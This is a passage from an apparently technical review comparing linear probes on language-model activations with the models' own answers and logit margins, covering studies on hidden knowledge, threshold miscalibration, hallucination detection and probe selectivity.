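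In Liu and colleagues' results, the mean squared error across the six benchmarks was 0.105 for the small transformer and 0.142 for the linear probe, which was close to guessing on several of them. The sample needed for a given precision is proportional to this error, so the small transformer would reduce the sample by roughly a quarter. A full test of OLMo-3-7B takes 47 minutes, so it would take many evaluations to save the 8.4 hours spent on set-up.

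## Probes against the model's own output scores

A probe that forecasts a benchmark score can save time, but running the benchmark would give the same information. A probe would be more valuable if it revealed ability that the benchmark missed. Researchers call this hidden knowledge, where the right answer can be read from a model's activations even though the model answers wrongly. Model quality here means how well a model can tell right answers from wrong ones. A model's outputs include its answers and the scores it assigns to possible answers.

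### A model that always says yes

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) studied an extreme case in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%. A linear probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964 and classified 90% of them correctly.

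Several controls make simple explanations less likely. Each invalid conclusion differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning, such as an added "not" or two swapped names. The problems used 30 logical structures, each in 20 subject areas. The researchers trained the probe on 29 structures and tested it on the 30th, so it couldn't succeed by recognising a structure it had seen in training. Its AUROC was at least 0.90 on every held-out structure.

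Classifiers that used only the text did much worse. Word overlap between premises and conclusion had an AUROC of 0.759, and a general-purpose text encoder reached 0.642. On 73 foils with almost exactly the same words as the valid conclusion, the probe still reached 0.897.

However, a probe still reached an AUROC of 0.817 without the premises, because some foils were implausible on their own. Negated conclusions were especially easy to spot this way (0.933). For foils that only swapped who did what, the AUROC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. The model was therefore checking conclusions against premises to some extent, but the score of 0.964 overstates how well it did so.

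### The same verdict in the logits

Comparing 50% accuracy with an AUROC of 0.964 is misleading. Accuracy depends on where the model draws the line between YES and NO, but AUROC doesn't. A fairer comparison uses the model's logit margin:

margin = score for YES − score for NO

A model that must choose between the two words outputs YES when the margin is above zero. Suppose two valid conclusions have margins of 5.1 and 4.3, and two invalid ones have margins of 3.2 and 2.4. The model outputs YES for all four and scores 50%, even though both valid conclusions have higher margins than the invalid ones. With a threshold of 3.75 instead of zero, it would score 100%.

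Something similar happened in Qwen3-0.6B. All 1,200 margins were above zero, and their average was 4.6 standard deviations above it. Yet the margin had an AUROC of 0.887 without a probe or any training. Villuri and colleagues fitted a new threshold on 29 structures and tested it on the 30th, which raised accuracy to 81.0%. Using the median margin as the threshold worked equally well and required knowing only that half the conclusions were valid.

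Most of the apparently hidden knowledge was therefore already in the model's outputs. Better prompting could also reveal it without access to the logits. Adding four worked examples to the prompt raised accuracy to 81.4%, mainly by shifting the margins so that about half fell below zero. Letting the model reason for up to 2,048 tokens raised it to 90.2%, about the same as the probe's accuracy.

The original test failed because of its threshold, which depends heavily on the prompt. Across 90 combinations of model, wording, answer labels and option order, accuracy was lower the further the average margin was from zero (Spearman −0.93), while the margin's AUROC varied much less. Rewording the question could therefore change how models rank by plain accuracy.

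### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

When a model's answers are no better than chance, comparing the margin with a probe can help explain why. Villuri and colleagues distinguish three regimes:

| Regime | Margin's AUROC | Probe's AUROC | What could recover the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | A new threshold or worked examples |
| Concealed | Near 0.5 | High | Access to the activations |
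| Absent | Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | Neither |

The concealed regime is the only one in which probing the model reveals something that the output scores don't show. "Absent" means that a linear probe finds nothing, so the model might still solve the problem by reasoning aloud.

To test the distinction, the researchers designed a maze task in which the wording of an answer doesn't reveal whether it is correct. An ant follows moves such as "3 units left", and the model must say whether a proposed final position is correct. Every incorrect position is the true endpoint of another path with the same number of steps. A probe given only the proposed position had an AUROC of exactly 0.500.

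Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six steps, the margin's AUROC was 0.538 and the probe's was 0.581, so both gave almost no information about the answer. On paths of two or three steps, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704. A version with 1.7 billion parameters was miscalibrated. Its margin had an AUROC of 0.799, but its accuracy was 52.5% until a threshold correction raised it to 70.9%.

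These results show that the method doesn't find hidden knowledge everywhere, but they include no clear case of concealment. The short paths come closest, but the probe was only moderately accurate on them.

The three regimes leave out a fourth failure, in which the margin ranks the conclusions in reverse. When the researchers replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters, the margin of a 4-billion-parameter model had an AUROC as low as 0.03. At that value the ranking is almost perfectly reversed, so no threshold could fix the model's answers.

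### The gap in larger models

The probe's advantage over the margin shrank as the models grew:

| | 0.6 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free response | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, choosing between YES and NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy, fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| Margin's AUROC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe's AUROC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
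| Probe's advantage | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The largest model did worse than the mid-sized one in free response because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO. Forcing a choice between the two words solved this problem without access to activations.

The shrinking gap is partly a ceiling effect. An AUROC of 0.980 leaves only 0.020 to gain, and the probe gained about 40% of that, versus about two-thirds of the possible gain in the smallest model. The uncertainty range for the gap at 8 billion parameters also extends almost to zero. A harder task would better show whether concealment fades with size.

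The probe also ranked these models poorly. The smallest model scored close to the others, and the two larger ones scored the same. The margin separated the smallest model from the others more clearly, and forced-choice accuracy ranked all three in order of size.

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, report a gap between probe accuracy and answer accuracy that didn't shrink. They asked models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters about imaginary worlds whose rules contradict common sense, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer. On 80 questions, linear probes found the answer that fitted the stated evidence at least 96.9% of the time, while the models' Yes or No answers were right only 35.0–52.5% of the time.

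This compares a probe with the model's answers, so a badly placed threshold could explain some of the difference. A model that always answered No would have scored 52.5%, the top of the range. But no constant answer could score below 47.5%, so the weakest models must have favoured the wrong answer on some questions. Ding and Zhang also applied the output weights to an intermediate layer and got only 50–58%, but the answer might still be readable from the final margin between Yes and No. They released the Yes and No probabilities for every question, so other researchers can calculate the margin's AUROC. If it is near 0.5, this would be a much clearer case of concealment than the maze.

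When a probe's score and a model's accuracy aren't directly comparable, either can be higher. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2 on facts about entities that occurred only once in its training text. The 7-billion-parameter model chose the right one of four options 54% of the time, while a linear probe for correctness scored 84%. They interpret this gap as knowledge that the model fails to express, although they warn that the two scores aren't directly comparable. For common entities, the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 92% and the probe scored 72%, which by the same reasoning would mean that the model expresses knowledge it doesn't have.

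### Answers in the model's own words

Villuri and colleagues asked models to write the conclusion themselves, then trained probes to predict whether it was correct. Unlike a YES or NO, a longer answer has many visible features that could show whether it is right, so they used ten of these as a baseline, including length, format and completeness.

With answers labelled by keyword matching, the text features had an AUROC of 0.870 and the probe 0.856. When two stronger language models judged the 4-billion-parameter model's answers, the text features scored 0.947 and the probe 0.818. Adding the probe's information to the text features didn't help. The models often failed by writing fragments or half-conclusions, which are easy to recognise without looking inside the model.

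The choice of labels mattered too. With keyword matching, 15.7% of answers were counted as strictly correct, compared with 5.5% with the judges. Keyword matching depends partly on how an answer looks, so a probe can predict these labels by detecting that appearance.

Kirin found something similar when using a probe to choose the best of four generated answers. On 39 questions with both right and wrong answers, the probe chose a right one 34 times, compared with 23 expected by chance. A selector based on the answer's length, whether it had a final-answer line and whether it had hit the token limit chose a right one 35 times. Kirin then made sure every question had four complete answers. The probe now succeeded on 27 of 32 questions and the selector on 24, a difference that could be due to chance.

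The problem is common in research on detecting hallucinations, which are fluent but false answers. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detection methods. On HaluEval, a popular test set that provides ready-made right and wrong answers, a simple measure of text similarity reached an AUROC of 0.98. High probe scores on that set are therefore weak evidence of an internal signal.

But text similarity was no better than chance on answers that models had written freely. Two kinds of supervised probe still reached about 0.91 on one set of these answers, HaluBench, while every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on the other, RAGTruth. The HaluBench result suggests that probes can detect more than text similarity can, although a baseline trained on length and completeness would be a harder test.

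### A 40% gap on factual questions

The best-known evidence for hidden knowledge comes from Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out: Hidden Factual Knowledge in LLMs*, which is unrelated to the vision study with the same main title. They asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 facts, such as who wrote a book or which company made a vehicle. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers, had another language model mark them, and added the right answer if it was missing. They then measured

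K = pairs with the right answer scored higher ÷ all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

The researchers asked Gemma 2 9B who makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. The candidates included two right answers and four wrong ones, making eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The model was more likely to write the right answer than the wrong one in three pairs, so K, the share of pairs ordered correctly, was 0.375. When the researchers asked the model whether each answer was correct and used the probability of "correct" as the score, K rose to 0.625. A linear probe on the activations ordered all eight pairs correctly.

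On average, K was 40% higher for the probe than for the best output score. The difference was 57% for Gemma but 14% for Llama. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though none of the 1,000 samples was right. Repeating the ordinary test many more times would probably not have revealed this knowledge.

This seems to contradict the results on logic, where the probe's advantage almost disappeared at 8 billion parameters. A shifted threshold can't explain the difference, because adding the same amount to every answer's score leaves K unchanged. Gekhman and colleagues compared their probe with output scores, but the studies differ in several other ways that could explain it.

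The 40% is a relative increase, so a rise in K from 0.50 to 0.70 would be a 40% increase. On the same scale, the probe's advantage on logic was about 9% in the smallest model and 1% in the largest. The gap between the studies is still large, but on logic the larger models had little room for improvement.

The probe also had an advantage over the output scores because it was trained on 2,000 labelled questions about the same four kinds of fact, though not the same facts. Villuri and colleagues gave their probe a similar advantage, but every answer to their logic questions was a single word. The factual answers varied in wording, so a probe could learn which kinds of name tend to be right. A classifier trained on the text of the same answers would show how much this matters.

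Hidden knowledge may also be more common for facts than for logic. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations or another model's. Both kinds of probe usually worked about equally well, because different models tend to get the same questions right. On questions where the two models disagreed, probes using the model's own activations did about 5% better for facts but no better for maths. One explanation is that recalling a fact depends on what a particular model has memorised, while any capable model can represent what makes a maths problem hard.

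By contrast, Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, found that the gap between probes and the model's answers was small on knowledge tests and larger on tests of reasoning, truthfulness and bias. On BBQ, a bias test where "undetermined" is right about half the time, Llama 3.1 8B chose that option in only 13–27% of cases, while probes chose it in 38–51%. This underuse of one option resembles the effect of a misplaced threshold, so a simple correction to that option's score might close part of the gap.

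The subject of the questions therefore can't fully explain the disagreement. Researchers could separate the effects of subject and format by asking the model for a YES or NO on Gekhman and colleagues' facts, using closely matched wrong answers, and comparing the probe with the logit margin.

For now, the practical gain from hidden knowledge is modest. Gekhman and colleagues' models answered 21.2% of questions correctly when they wrote the most likely word at each step. Choosing the most probable of the 1,000 samples raised this to 22.3%, and choosing with the probe raised it to 23.7%. When the researchers added the right answer to sets of samples that lacked it, choosing with the probe reached 32.0%, but that requires already knowing the answer.

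### What the probe learns and what the model uses

A probe can also succeed by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used control tasks to test for this in probes that labelled words as nouns, verbs and so on. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same in every sentence, so a probe could get these labels right only by memorising them. Selectivity, the gap between real and control accuracy, differed greatly between two kinds of probe:

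| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes were almost equally accurate, but the neural network probe could memorise nearly all the random labels, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about the language model.

Selectivity can also rank representations differently from accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe reached 96.3% accuracy on an untrained network, so accuracy alone barely distinguished that network from a trained one.

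The probes on the logic task were linear, which limits how much of the reasoning they could compute themselves. Their AUROC was at most 0.60 in the first few layers of Qwen3-0.6B and reached 0.95 by layer 16. If the probes had computed the answers themselves, their AUROC should have been higher in the early layers.

A model may not use information that is present in its activations. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Tense was useless for this task, yet probes could still identify it in new sentences about 80% of the time. Probes did almost equally well on networks trained on mixed tenses.

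Researchers have to change a model's activations to find out whether it uses some information. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposed removing a property from the activations and measuring how the model's performance changes. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, did a related test on a truthfulness probe in Gemma-2-9B. They ranked SAE features by how closely they aligned with the probe and by how much they affected the output, and the two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that ranked high on both changed up to 27% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only on alignment with the probe and 1% for random features.

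Ding and Zhang found mixed evidence that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model uses their probe's main direction. Removing that direction from one layer erased 96% of the difference between the model's outputs for a question and its reverse. But moving the activation along the direction hardly changed the model's final Yes or No answers.

Interventions can look more impressive when they are built using the right answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) raised Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy on 25 tasks from 46% to 85% by rotating one activation before the model answered. They built a separate direction for each question, using activations they already knew would produce the right answer. When they averaged the directions within each task, accuracy stayed at 46%, so the method can't yet help with questions whose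 answers nobody has checked.
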